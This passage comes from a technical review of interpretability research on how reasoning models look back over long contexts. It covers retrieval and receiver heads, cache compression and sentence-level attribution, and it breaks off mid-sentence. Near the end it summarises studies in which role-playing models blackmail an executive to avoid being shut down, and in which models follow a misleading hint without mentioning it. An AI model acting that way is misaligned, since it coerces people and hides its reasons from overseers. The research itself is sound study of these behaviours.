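Real competitors don't all score zero. If their scores follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 2, the few high ones dominate the sum, which becomes about 7.4 times as large, and the matching position is left with 9 per cent. A long-range head therefore needs a sharp match, in which the query fits the right key much better than it fits any of several thousand others. (The weight that goes elsewhere may do little harm, since an average over thousands of unrelated values tends to cancel out, but the value the head was after still arrives weakened.)

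### Matching two copies of a label

A match is likely to be sharp when both positions hold a copy of the same label. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, found this arrangement while studying how models track what characters in a story believe. In one story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The researchers ask the model what Bob believes the bottle contains.

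In Prakash and colleagues' account, the model labels each character, object and drink by its order of appearance, so Bob is the first character, the bottle the first object and beer the first drink. The model copies the labels for Bob and the bottle to the position of "beer", where they act as an address. The same position holds the label "first drink", which is the payload. When the question mentions Bob and the bottle, the model copies their labels to the last position of the prompt, where they act as a pointer. An attention head there forms its query from the pointer. This query matches the key formed from the address, so the head copies the payload to the last position. Another lookup then uses "first drink" as its pointer and retrieves the word "beer". Prakash and colleagues call each of these lookups a lookback.

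Induction is simpler than a lookback because the second "Aunt" in the "Aunt Sally" example needs only its own identity to form a matching query. In a lookback, the earlier token and the later token that looks back to it both receive their copy of the matching information from elsewhere. The model can therefore store an entry while it processes the story, before it sees the question, and retrieve it at any later mention of the same character and object.

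The evidence comes from activation patching on pairs of stories, layer by layer, mainly in Llama-3-70B-Instruct. Each experiment used 80 pairs that the model answered correctly. To test the final lookup, the researchers used a second story that introduced the characters and objects in the opposite order and had different drinks. In one example, the correct answer was "coffee" for the first story and "tea" for the second. They copied the residual vector at the last position from the second run into the first. When they copied it after layer 56, the model answered "tea", so the vector already contained the drink. When they copied it between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer", which is wrong for both stories. The vector apparently held only the label "first drink" at those layers, and the model looked up the first drink in the story it was processing. This result would not be expected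 if the model simply carried the answer forward.

To test the stored entries, Prakash and colleagues swapped the two sentences of a story, so that each drink took the other's place in the order. They then replaced the vector at "beer" in the original run with the one for "beer" in the swapped version, and did the same for "coffee". When they did this anywhere between layers 33 and 38, the model named the other drink, even though the text had not changed. The question comes after these positions and can draw on them only through their keys and values, so the replaced vectors affected the answer through the cache channel.

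A third pair of results is the evidence that both copies come from one source. Changing the order labels at the names and objects themselves had little effect, as expected if the address and the pointer change together and still match. When the researchers held the vectors at the drinks fixed, so that only the pointer could change, the answer flipped.

Some stories also state that one character can see what the other does. Patching the sentence that states this changed the answer in layers 10 to 23, and patching the later question and answer tokens changed it after layer 31. In the layers between, the answer changed only when both places were patched together. Prakash and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between an address from one run and a pointer from the other. Patching only one place would therefore have shown no effect in the layers where the lookup seems to happen. The lookup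 may fetch the order label of the character being watched, but the evidence they offer for this is tentative.

All of this happens over a very short distance. The story about Bob and Carla has 34 words, and "beer" is about 20 words from the point where the answer begins, so dilution hardly matters. Prakash and colleagues wrote such simple stories because they needed a task that models could solve reliably and whose elements they could change one at a time. They found similar effects in similar layers on BigToM, an existing set of more natural stories, but they call this result preliminary because those stories didn't allow all of the experiments. None of the models wrote a reasoning trace before answering. The study shows that transformers can learn this kind of lookup, but not whether it works across thousands of tokens.

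### Retrieval heads

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) had found evidence of longer-range lookups a year earlier, in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*. They used the needle-in-a-haystack test, in which they hid a sentence in a long, unrelated text and asked a question that only this sentence answers. One hidden sentence said that the best way to enjoy San Francisco on a sunny day is to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park.

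They credit a head with copying a token if, at the moment the model writes that token, the head's largest attention weight falls on the same token inside the needle. With $k$ for the tokens of the needle and $g_h$ for the tokens that head $h$ copied, the score is

$$\text{retrieval score}(h) = \frac{|g_h \cap k|}{|k|}$$

A head that copies nine tokens of a ten-token needle scores 0.9. Wu and colleagues averaged the score over about 600 tests per model, using texts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens with the needle at ten depths. They called a head a retrieval head if its average exceeded 0.1. In every model they examined, only about 3 to 6 per cent of heads met this threshold, while 45 to 73 per cent scored exactly zero. In a version of Llama 2 7B trained for long texts, 12 heads copied at least part of the needle in every test.

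The same heads had high retrieval scores before and after further training for long contexts or chat. Scores in a base model and its descendants had a correlation above 0.8, compared with less than 0.1 between model families. Reasoning models probably also inherit their retrieval heads from their base models, though Wu and colleagues did not test any.

Masking the 50 strongest retrieval heads brought every model's needle score below 50, whereas masking random heads did much less damage. When only the strongest few were masked, the model often still retrieved part of the needle, for example the sandwich without the park, because weaker heads found some of it. When a model made up an answer, its retrieval heads mostly attended to the first token of the text, which carries little information and which many heads attend to by default. *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?* (2026) found effects of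 similar size in models that also process images, where masking such heads reduced the score on a set of questions about long documents from 48.2 to 5.7 per cent. Heads identified in texts of 8,000 or 128,000 tokens also mattered at other lengths, so models don't seem to need a separate set of heads for each range.

Wu and colleagues also masked retrieval heads in Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, a chat model, on three sets of questions, including GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Masking hardly changed accuracy when the model had to answer at once, but lowered it considerably when the model wrote out a chain of thought first. The typical error was to overlook something in the question. This suggests that a model repeatedly looks back at the question while it writes a chain of thought, and relies more on knowledge in its weights when it answers directly. But the test does not separate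 lookups in the prompt from lookups in earlier steps of the chain.

A more basic limitation of the retrieval score as a guide to carried state is that it counts only literal copying. It would not count what the head in Claude 3.5 Haiku did when it attended from "Ivory" to an unrelated "a" and found information about Zambia there. It might not count receiver heads either, which concentrate on a few earlier sentences of a trace. *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) still uses the 2024 definition, while *Not All Heads Matter* (2024) argues that this definition gives too many heads a score of zero to rank them. *Not All Heads Matter* added test examples that require some reasoning as well as retrieval, and the resulting ranking better identified which heads need a full cache.

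### Lookups during a reasoning trace

In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026) used a counting task to examine in more detail what happens while a model reasons. They scattered short records, each giving a city's score, through long passages and asked models how many records there were. The two small models they studied most closely, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, can answer either directly or after a reasoning trace.

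When models answer directly, some heads at the last position spread their attention over most of the records. In a reasoning trace, the models list the records one by one, and just before each new item, certain heads attend mainly to the next record in the prompt. In passages of about 1,000 tokens, the median accuracy of direct answers across 12 groups of models fell from 100 per cent for three records to zero for twenty. Reasoning raised accuracy by 28 to 63 percentage points, averaged over all lengths up to 20,000 tokens and all counts up to twenty records.

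Accuracy still falls with length. With five records, Gemma-4-E4B in reasoning mode got every count right at 1,000 tokens but only 43.3 per cent at 20,000. Shan and colleagues suggest a simple model in which each lookup fails independently with probability $\gamma$, so that all $N$ succeed with probability $(1-\gamma)^N$. Under this model, 43.3 per cent accuracy with five records implies a failure rate of about 15 per cent per lookup. The real errors may not be independent, and some may be unrelated to attention.

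To check that the heads matter, the researchers selected those that attended most to the next record and switched them off partway through the list, in prompts of about 10,000 tokens. Qwen then failed to produce the right next item 60 percentage points more often, and Gemma 80 points more often. Switching off random heads from the same layers raised the failure rates by 10 and 6.7 points. The comparison is less clear-cut for the final count, because switching off random heads also raised the failure rates by 36.7 and 56.7 points, compared with 100 for the selected heads.

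These heads need information about which record comes next. Shan and colleagues could tell an item's place in the list from the internal state at the end of that item 98 per cent of the time, but the items in that test were numbered, so the written number could account for the result. Their patching experiment on lists without numbers is more informative. They replaced the state in one layer at an item in the middle of the list with the state from the following item. The text still named the earlier city, but the model skipped a record and continued as if it had already listed the later city in 24 of 30 trials for Qwen and 21 of 30 for Gemma. When they patched an item with its own state, Qwen never skipped a record and Gemma did so in 2 of 30 trials. After a skip, the list nearly always continued correctly from the new place, although the new city was by then in the text and could have guided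 the next lookup. The transplanted state also contains the content of the record, so the model may be tracking the last city it found rather than a count.

Du, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Which Heads Matter for Reasoning?*, looked for long-range heads in ordinary mathematical reasoning, without deciding in advance what the heads should be doing. They gave each head that stores keys and values a number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 and mixed two versions of its output:

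$$\alpha \cdot \text{full attention} + (1-\alpha) \cdot \text{local attention}$$

Local attention covers only the first few tokens of the text and the most recent ones. The researchers kept the model's weights fixed and used reinforcement learning to adjust only each head's $\alpha$, rewarding correct final answers and penalizing large values of $\alpha$. A head's $\alpha$ stays high if cutting the head off from the middle of the text makes the model give fewer correct answers.

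In three reasoning models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, Du and colleagues saved 20 to 60 per cent of the cache, with almost no loss of accuracy, by giving some heads only a partial cache. When they gave a full cache only to heads chosen by a method for recall tasks, the models tended to keep reasoning until they ran out of tokens. The heads used for recall are therefore not enough for long reasoning. The heads that the training procedure keeps may not all be indispensable, since a different selection might have worked equally well.

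### Cache compression as a deletion experiment

Engineers delete cache entries to save memory, which long traces use up quickly. Their benchmarks are also useful for interpretability because they test whether a model still reaches the right answer after losing most of its stored state partway through its reasoning.

A typical method lets the cache grow to a fixed budget, gives every entry a score, deletes those with the lowest scores and repeats this as the model writes. Many methods base the score on how much attention an entry has received from a set $\mathcal{T}$ of recent positions, for example

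$$s_j = \max_{\tau \in \mathcal{T}} a_{\tau j}$$

where $a_{\tau j}$ is the weight that position $\tau$ gave to entry $j$. Some take the average in place of the maximum. Once an entry is gone, no later query can reach it, however well the two would have matched.

Liu, Palnitkar and colleagues (2025), in *Hold Onto That Thought*, compared five methods on reasoning models. SnapKV-D, their extension of an earlier method, scores entries by the attention from a recent window and updates the scores every 128 steps. H2O adds up the attention each entry has received so far and also keeps the latest entries. StreamingLLM ignores attention and keeps the first few tokens and the latest ones. R-KV combines attention with a penalty for keys that resemble other keys, and KNorm keeps keys with a small norm. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the percentages of correct answers on GSM8K and on MATH-500, a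 set of competition problems, were as follows:

| Method | GSM8K, 128 entries | GSM8K, 512 entries | MATH-500, 128 entries | MATH-500, 512 entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SnapKV-D | 72 | 72 | 42 | 41 |
| H2O | 37 | 61 | 20 | 36 |
| StreamingLLM | 6 | 56 | 3 | 29 |
| R-KV | 5 | 17 | 3 | 2 |
| KNorm | 0 | 28 | 0 | 6 |

With the full cache, the model scored 70 on GSM8K and 46 on MATH-500. SnapKV-D therefore lost little or nothing with 128 entries, while other methods with equally many entries failed almost completely. Which entries remain matters far more here than how many. (The researchers drew 100 questions for each of two random seeds, so a difference of two or three points means nothing.)

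The uncompressed score of 46 is surprisingly low. In a later study, *BeaconKV* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), the same model solved 86.7 per cent of MATH-500 with a budget of only 1,024 entries. The model could write up to 32,768 tokens in that study, and a tighter length limit is a likely reason for the lower score. If so, the table gives little evidence about the longest traces, where a model might need to look back furthest.

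Kim and colleagues also found a weakness in scoring entries by recent attention. In one trace by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a head attended mostly to nearby text, but at tokens 1,068 and 1,090 it attended to a stretch between about tokens 100 and 450 that contained the plan for the solution and the problem's conditions. A method that uses only the last few dozen queries could delete that stretch shortly before the head attends to it. But the queries that attend far back resemble one another even when they occur at different times, so BeaconKV keeps a small, varied sample of past queries and uses them, along with recent ones, to choose which entries to retain.

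On AIME 2024, a set of difficult competition problems, Qwen3-14B reached 57.9 per cent with this method and a budget of 1,024 entries. Choosing the entries with the first and latest queries instead gave 23.8 per cent at the same budget. The gap suggests that some distant entries hold information that the model needs and cannot easily get from the rest of the cache. Even when the entries are chosen well, accuracy falls at small budgets. Qwen3-4B solved 54.4 per cent of the programming problems in LiveCodeBench with the full cache, 51.1 per cent with about 2,000 entries and 42.2 per cent with about 1,000. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on AIME 2024, accuracy fell from 55.4 per cent at 4,096 entries to 39.2 per cent at 1,024 and 23.3 per cent at 256.

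Heads also differ in how many stored entries they need. In *ReasonAlloc*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) counted how many positions cover 93 per cent of a head's attention. Some heads in distilled DeepSeek models needed nearly 500, while others in the same layer needed fewer than 50. Their method divides a fixed total budget unevenly among layers and heads, and uses an existing scoring rule to choose which entries to keep. On MATH-500 and AIME 2024, this performed better than equal shares, with the largest gains at budgets of 128 to 512 tokens. They had to guarantee each head a minimum share, because a head that briefly gets a small budget loses the entries that would have shown it needed a larger one. In these experiments, the attention measured late in a trace therefore depends partly on which entries were deleted earlier.

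### Why surviving a deletion proves little

Suppose a trace states that $x = 12$ at position 300 and again at position 900. If an experimenter deletes either statement, the model can read the other and give the same answer. Each statement therefore looks unnecessary, although the model would fail if the experimenter deleted both.

In the counting task, Shan and colleagues waited until the models had finished listing the records, then kept the written trace fixed and set the internal states at the original records in the prompt to zero. The models gave the right count as often as before, 97 per cent of the time for Qwen and 70 per cent for Gemma. When the researchers zeroed the states in the trace instead, accuracy fell to 1 per cent for Qwen and 15 per cent for Gemma. The head experiments show that the models had looked up the original records one at a time while writing the list. By the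 end, the list contained what they needed to count, so they no longer needed the originals.

A copy of deleted information can also exist outside the text, because cache entries computed before the deletion can retain that information's effects. A model can also work out a lost result again, which lengthens the trace without harming the answer. Liu, Palnitkar and colleagues found that some methods produce longer traces at small budgets, so equal accuracy does not mean that the model reasoned in the same way.

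The choice of which entries to delete also introduces bias. A method that deletes entries that received little attention tends to remove ones that are easy to spare, so its success isn't evidence about the entries it keeps. SnapKV-D shows that a small, well-chosen cache of 128 entries can be enough for many problems. But the selection changes as the model writes, so this result doesn't show that the same 128 entries held the state of the computation throughout.

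Deleting entries in groups would reveal some of the duplication. But a single trace has millions of pairs of positions, and if the model has stored a result in three places, deleting any two still leaves a copy.

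## Mapping a 4,000-token reasoning trace sentence by sentence

Studying groups of tokens instead of single tokens leaves far fewer combinations to test. Bogdan and colleagues grouped tokens into sentences. Their 20 traces from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B average 144 sentences of about 29 tokens each, which gives about 10,300 pairs of sentences per trace, compared with 8.9 million pairs of tokens.

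"Thought Anchors: Which LLM Reasoning Steps Matter?" divides traces into sentences because a sentence is more coherent than a token and often matches one of the steps a language model picks out when it divides up a trace. Paragraphs are more likely to combine several steps. The paper looks for sentences with an outsized influence on the rest of a trace, which it calls thought anchors. It uses three methods: having the model rewrite the trace from a given sentence onwards, finding the sentences on which certain attention heads concentrate, and blocking attention to one sentence at a time.

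To choose the problems, they ran the model ten times on each of 1,000 competition questions from the MATH dataset. They picked ten that the model solved between 25 and 75 per cent of the time, and kept one correct and one incorrect trace for each. This selection suits resampling, which can only detect an influence on the answer if the answer varies, but it leaves out problems that the model nearly always gets right or wrong. GPT-4o then labelled every sentence by its function. Calculations made up 33 per cent of sentences, recalled facts 20 per cent, plans 16 per cent, and expressions of uncertainty, including backtracking, 14 per cent.

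### A trace that starts with the wrong answer

One of the problems asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, which makes 20 for the five digits. The first 6 is 0110 in binary, and its leading zero doesn't count, so the answer is 19.

The model begins with the wrong answer. In sentence 8 it multiplies 5 by 4 to get 20, and in sentence 11 it repeats this as the result. (The published transcript numbers its sentences from 0.) In sentence 12 it considers checking the result, either by converting the number or by looking for a leading zero. In sentence 13 it proposes to work out the decimal value and count the binary digits from that. By sentence 32 it has

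$$6 \cdot 65{,}536 + 6 \cdot 4{,}096 + 6 \cdot 256 + 6 \cdot 16 + 6 = 419{,}430$$

This lies between $2^{18} = 262{,}144$ and $2^{19} = 524{,}288$, so the number has 19 binary digits, as the model states in sentence 41.

Sentence 43 contrasts this result with the earlier 20. The model then repeats the whole conversion and gets the same value. Sentence 65 is a question about why the two answers differ, and sentence 66 reads "Ah, perhaps because leading zeros are not counted." Bogdan and colleagues describe this as the resolution of the conflict, but the model returns to 20 in sentence 68, and sentence 71 is a question about which answer is correct. Continuations were not all correct until after sentence 73.

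### Why a forced early answer misses sentence 13

Earlier studies often measured the importance of a step by making the model answer before it had finished. Bogdan and colleagues tested this approach too. They stopped the trace after each sentence, added a phrase that introduces the final answer, and collected 100 answers. They then compared the answers before and after each sentence was in place, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution $p$ is from another, $q$:

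$$D_{KL}[p \,\|\, q] = \sum_a p(a) \log \frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$$

It is zero when the distributions are identical. If 30 per cent of answers are correct in $p$ and 80 per cent in $q$, and all the wrong answers are the same, it is 0.58.

In the base-16 trace, forced answers at sentence 13 have zero accuracy. By then the model has written an argument for 20 and a plan for another calculation, but not the result of that calculation. Forcing an answer prevents the model from writing out the conversion, which takes nearly thirty more sentences, so adding the plan doesn't change accuracy.

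This measure tends to credit later sentences that state a result, even if the model would almost always have written them once it had chosen the plan. Calculations had the highest scores across all 20 traces.

### Resampling from each sentence

To score a sentence $S_i$ by resampling, Bogdan and colleagues cut the trace just before it and had the model write 100 continuations, or rollouts. Each rollout begins with a replacement sentence $T_i$ and ends with an answer. They compared these answers with those from 100 rollouts that keep $S_i$ and start just after it.

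A replacement often has the same meaning as the original, in which case it provides little evidence about what would happen without it. To filter out such cases, the researchers used a small separate network that turns each sentence into a vector, and measured the cosine similarity of the two vectors. They counted a replacement as different, written $T_i \not\approx S_i$, if the similarity was below 0.8, the median in their data. The counterfactual importance of a sentence is then

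$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{KL}\left[\, p(A'_{S_i} \mid T_i \not\approx S_i) \,\|\, p(A_{S_i}) \,\right]$$

where $A'_{S_i}$ is the answer of a rollout that replaces the sentence and $A_{S_i}$ the answer of one that keeps it. The rollouts that keep $S_i$ can also serve as those that replace $S_{i+1}$. Even so, 100 rollouts at each of 144 sentences, with half the trace still to write on average, come to about 30 million tokens for one trace.

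In the base-16 problem, expected accuracy falls steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12 and then rises sharply with sentence 13, which has the highest counterfactual importance in the trace. Of five replacements for sentence 13, two led to a correct answer. In both, the model set out to convert the number, in one case to decimal first. Another replacement led to a wrong answer even though the model started by writing the first 6 as 0110, which contains the leading zero that explains the correct answer.

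Across all the traces, plans and expressions of uncertainty had higher counterfactual importance than recalled facts and calculations. Calculations also had fewer replacements with a different meaning, because the text before them often determines what comes next.

A sentence with a low score may still be necessary for the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that evaluates a logical expression and gets the right answer wherever it resumes. A step that works out part of the expression is logically necessary, but if the model always writes it correctly, resampling shows no effect, because resampling finds the points where the trace could have gone another way.

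The scores of single sentences are noisy. Du and colleagues calculate that with 50 rollouts on each side, a change in probability must be about 0.28 in the worst case for a test to detect it four times out of five. By the same formula, 100 rollouts lower this to 0.20, or 0.24 if the filter discards half the replacements. At the usual 5 per cent threshold, about seven sentences in a trace of 144 would also appear significant by chance. Averages over many sentences of the same type are more reliable. Estimated KL divergences tend to be too high when there are few rollouts, but this would mostly inflate the scores of calculations, so noise is unlikely to explain why plans score higher.

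Du and colleagues object that a KL divergence doesn't show whether a sentence moved the model towards or away from its answer, and that shifts among irrelevant answers can inflate it. They instead use the signed change in the probability of the final answer when the step is added.

Resampling can also show how one sentence affects another. Bogdan and colleagues measured how much more often a given later sentence, or one close to it in meaning, appears when $S_i$ stays in place than when something different replaces it. In one incorrect trace, the model must find how many more 4s than 8s appear in a book's page numbers, which run from 1 to 488. It counts 48 fours in the units place, one too few, and gets 89 instead of 90. The sentence adding up the fours to 187 made the model 22 percentage points less likely to go back later and check the hundreds place. The sentence stating the difference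 of 89 and a later one remarking that this seemed large both made several later checks more likely, but none of those checks corrected the answer in this trace.

These are total effects, which pass through the text channel and the cache channel together.

### Receiver heads

If a sentence keeps affecting the text long after the model wrote it, some attention heads probably keep reading from its cached entries. To look for such heads, Bogdan and colleagues averaged each head's attention weights over all pairs of tokens in two sentences. This gives a weight $A_{ij}$ from a later sentence $i$ to an earlier sentence $j$. They then averaged the attention that sentence $j$ receives from all sentences at least four places later in a trace of $n$ sentences:

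$$v_j = \frac{1}{n-j-3} \sum_{i=j+4}^{n} A_{ij}$$

For each head, the kurtosis of these values measures how strongly a few sentences stand out from the rest:

$$\text{kurtosis} = \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_j (v_j - \bar v)^4}{\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_j (v_j - \bar v)^2\right)^2}$$

Values that follow a bell curve have a kurtosis of about 3. If one sentence out of 144 received all the attention, the kurtosis would be 142. Receiver heads are the attention heads with the highest average kurtosis across traces. Unlike retrieval heads, they don't have to copy any tokens.

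Some heads act as receiver heads fairly consistently. Heads' kurtosis values on one half of the problems had a correlation of .67 with their values on the other half. The top 16 heads also tended to focus attention on the same sentences, with an average correlation of .60 between pairs of heads. But randomly selected heads reached .45, so much of this agreement is not specific to receiver heads.

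Plans, expressions of uncertainty and checks of earlier work received the most attention through these heads, and calculations received very little. This matches the resampling results for plans and uncertainty but not for checks, which had low counterfactual importance. A sentence that announces a check may draw attention while the model carries out the check, without changing the final answer. Across sentences, attention from receiver heads correlated with the effect on later sentences in the resampling data (average correlation .22, positive in 18 of the 20 traces).

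In the base-16 trace, the sentences that receiver heads attend to most divide the text into recognisable parts, such as setting up the conversion, calculating the decimal value and checking it. Attention weights also take much less compute to obtain than millions of tokens of rollouts. But they don't show whether the model's output depends on the information those heads pick up.

To test this, Bogdan and colleagues switched off receiver heads while the model attempted 32 problems, 16 times each. For comparison, they switched off the same number of other heads from the same layers. With all heads working, the model answered correctly 64.1 per cent of the time.

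| Heads switched off, out of 1,920 | Accuracy without receiver heads | Accuracy without other heads |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 48.8% | 52.7% |
| 512 | 27.7% | 37.3% |

Switching off 128 heads of either kind made no significant difference. The gap at 512 heads is significant ($p = .02$) and may be an underestimate, because the comparison group had to include receiver heads in some late layers. So receiver heads matter somewhat more than other heads, but the difference is clear only after switching off over a quarter of all attention heads. By contrast, masking 50 retrieval heads was enough to ruin recall in the needle-in-a-haystack test. The ablation also removes everything else these heads do, so it can't show that the loss comes from failing to attend to anchor sentences.

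A sentence's position also affects its score. As the text grows, attention is spread over more of it, which lowers the scores of later sentences. If a head spreads its attention evenly over all the text so far, in a trace of 144 equally long sentences, the formula for $v_j$ gives sentence 1 a score about three times as high as sentence 100, although the head has no preference for either. An opposing effect is that heads tend to attend more to recent text, which raises the scores of late sentences because they are close to all the sentences that follow them.

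Bogdan and colleagues have no reason to expect these two effects to cancel. They dealt with the second only by leaving out the nearest sentences, though in exploratory checks they found no sign that position invalidated their findings. Sentences that check earlier work mostly occur in the second half of a trace and still score highly, so dilution alone can't explain the pattern. But position effects shared by all heads could account for some of the .45 correlation between random heads.

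*Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026), a paper on making it harder to train other models on a reasoning model's output, used the same kind of heads in a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Many high-scoring sentences were again plans or reflections on the reasoning. The paper also selected heads using kurtosis, so its result supports the pattern in another model but doesn't test the method independently.

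### Masking attention to one sentence

Resampling gives the total effect of a sentence, including effects that pass through the sentences in between. To isolate direct links, Bogdan and colleagues took the finished trace and blocked all attention to one sentence from every later token, in all layers and heads. They ran the model over the same text and compared its probabilities for each next token with those from the unmasked run. If $p_t$ is the original distribution for token $t$ and $p_t^{(-i)}$ the one with sentence $i$ masked, the effect on a later sentence $S_j$ is

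$$\text{effect}(i \to j) = \frac{1}{|S_j|} \sum_{t \in S_j} \log D_{KL}\left[\, p_t^{(-i)} \,\|\, p_t \,\right]$$

In the base-16 trace, local peaks in this matrix connect sentence 12, where the model considers checking its answer of 20, to sentence 43, where its answer is 19 instead. Other peaks connect sentence 43 to the question in sentence 65, and sentence 12 to the explanation in sentence 66. Two more connect the value 419,430 in sentence 32 to sentence 46, where the model decides to check its calculation, and to sentence 59, where it accepts the result.

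The masking scores agree only modestly with the effects measured by resampling. The correlation averaged .20 across the 20 traces and was positive in 19 of them. For sentences fewer than five apart, it rose to .34. Bogdan and colleagues regard these values as substantial, because the methods measure partly different things and resampling is noisy. Still, at .20, one ranking accounts for only about 4 per cent of the variation in the other.

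One reason to expect limited agreement is that the model wrote the later text with the masked sentence in its context. If sentence 13 is masked, sentences 15 to 32 still carry out the conversion it proposed, and most of their tokens are easy to predict from the lines just before them. Masking can therefore show little effect for a sentence that determined the course of the trace. It can also miss the effect of a result that appears more than once, such as the value in sentence 32, which sentence 33 repeats.

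Masking also doesn't separate the two channels, because it hides both the words of a sentence and anything else the model stored at their positions. Sentences 12 and 66 both mention leading zeros, so the link between them could come entirely from the words. The mask applies throughout the run, so later positions also compute their keys and values without access to the hidden sentence. Its remaining influence is in the tokens the model has already written.

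The masked input is also unlike anything the model receives in normal operation, so some of the measured effect may be a reaction to the gap itself.

### Measuring the probability of the sentence that was written

In *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) also keep the finished trace fixed, but consider only the probability the model assigns to the tokens it wrote. Their method, AttriCoT, removes one unit of text at a time, usually a step of the trace or a sentence of the question. It then measures the average log probability of the tokens in each later unit.

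The change in the written token's log probability shows whether a sentence made that token more or less likely, which the KL divergence does not. Suppose a model gives two possible tokens a probability of 0.5 each. If masking a sentence raises the written token's probability to 0.9, the divergence is 0.37. If masking lowers that probability to 0.1, the divergence is also 0.37. The log probability rises by 0.59 in the first case, which means the sentence had made the token less likely, and falls by 1.61 in the second, which means the sentence had supported it.

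Wei and colleagues approximate the average log probability $F_t$ of unit $t$ as a sum of contributions from the earlier units:

$$F_t \approx \gamma_t + \sum_{\tau < t} \beta_{\tau,t}\, I_\tau$$

where $I_\tau$ is 1 if unit $\tau$ is present and 0 if it is absent, and $\gamma_t$ is a constant. (Units of the question have similar terms.) When every run removes just one unit and the fit has no penalty on large coefficients, the best fit is exact. Each $\beta_{\tau,t}$ is simply the drop in log probability when unit $\tau$ is missing. The number of runs grows in proportion to the number of units, and no run has to generate any text.

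If two units can stand in for each other, such as two statements of the same value, both get a score near zero because a sum of separate contributions can't represent this redundancy. A variant that also removed random pairs of units needed twice as many runs and improved the results only slightly.

To compare methods, Wei and colleagues removed the units that each method ranked highest for a given later unit, up to 20 per cent of the earlier text. They measured how far the later unit's log probability fell as they removed more units, and used the area under the resulting curve as the score. For traces by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, AttriCoT scored 217 on GSM8K and 256 on MATH-500, while the masking method of Bogdan and colleagues scored 182 and 221. AttriCoT was ahead for all four models on all five datasets, except for Qwen3-8B on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, where the masking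 method scored 292.4 and AttriCoT 291.7.

The comparison somewhat favours AttriCoT, because the test removes text and measures the drop in log probability, which is also how AttriCoT assigns its scores. The test shows which method better predicts the effect of further deletions in a fixed text. It doesn't show whether the model would have reasoned differently without a sentence, because the model wrote the later text with the removed unit visible.

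Wei and colleagues also tried an approximation that takes less compute. It sets the attention to a unit to zero in a single layer, rescales the remaining weights and passes the result to the output, skipping any later layers. The keys and values at later positions don't change, so they can still carry the removed unit's effects. On GSM8K, the approximation scored only 87 for the 14-billion-parameter model, and 111 after some further training. One possible explanation for the low score is that much of a unit's influence passes through later cached entries, but the approximation also leaves out what happens in other layers, which may matter just as much.

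In AttriCoT's scores, the question's weight relative to the trace is highest at the beginning of the output. It then falls, usually starts to rise again between 20% and 40% of the way through, and peaks again between 50% and 80%. Wei and colleagues suggest that the model returns to the question to verify an answer it has reached, but they have not yet checked this.

### Results from other models

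Bogdan and colleagues repeated the resampling and the search for receiver heads on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. The same types of sentence ranked highest, but two other findings from the 14-billion-parameter model did not replicate. In that model, receiver heads were more common in later layers, and the sentences they attended to most received 1.8 times as much attention as in the base model without reasoning training. There is therefore little evidence that reasoning training in general creates these heads.

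Du and colleagues resampled traces from Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. They split the text at blank lines and pooled rollouts from neighbouring steps to detect smaller changes. Few steps changed the probability of the final answer by more than 0.1. In the smallest model, 1.8 per cent of steps did so without thinking mode, and even fewer did with it. In correct answers from the thinking mode, expressions of uncertainty and calculations were the steps most likely to have this effect. This matches the earlier work for uncertainty but not for calculations, which had low counterfactual importance in the MATH traces.

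A step's type is a poor guide to its effect. In one geometry problem, two steps each suggested there might be an error. The first did not change the probability of the final answer, but the second, which uncovered a wrong sign in a coordinate, raised it from about 52 to 94 per cent.

The main evidence for larger models comes from *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025), which studied four of them, including Qwen3-235B-A22B and DeepSeek-R1-0528. Its main tests used role-play instead of mathematics. Each model played an email assistant that learns that an executive is having an affair and is about to shut it down. For each model, *Thought Branches* resampled every sentence 100 times in 20 traces that ended in blackmail. Counterfactual importance was roughly the same for all types of sentence, so the advantage of plans over other sentences did not reappear.

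Macar and colleagues blame this on the models' tendency to bring back an idea after losing it. If a removed plan returns three sentences later, the outcome stays the same. They therefore counted how many times they had to resample before an idea stayed away, and called this its resilience. They also changed the importance formula to use only rollouts in which no later sentence resembles the removed one:

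$$\text{importance}^{++}(S_i) = D_{KL}\left[\, p(A'_{S_i} \mid \forall j \ge i: T_j \not\approx S_i) \,\|\, p(A_{S_i}) \,\right]$$

Plans again stood out by this measure, while statements about the model's own survival scored only about 0.001 to 0.003. But the new condition selects rollouts by what happens later in them. If the removed sentence is a plan to threaten the executive, most rollouts in which such a plan never reappears will not contain blackmail, so part of the high score for plans may come from the selection.

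In another experiment with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, Macar and colleagues gave the model 40 multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as a professor's opinion that the answer is B. For each question, they chose a trace that ended in the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then placed the first part of that trace after the same question without the hint, and had the model finish it 100 times. The model gave the hinted answer more often as they included more of the trace. This share usually rose gradually over the whole trace, with no jump at any one sentence, so a small set of anchors would not explain the hint's influence.

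## Why reading features one position at a time can miss the state

Macar and colleagues found that a misleading hint can affect an answer gradually over a whole trace, so no single position has to contain its full influence. Sparse autoencoders can miss this influence because they decompose the vector at each position separately. A later attention head reads many positions at once, and the information it combines may not appear in the feature list of any one position.

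### A running total that no position stores

Suppose an autoencoder finds features $d_i$ with strengths $f_i(x_s)$ at each earlier position $s$. If we leave out the constant, the error and the rescaling at the start of each layer, a head at a later position $t$ adds

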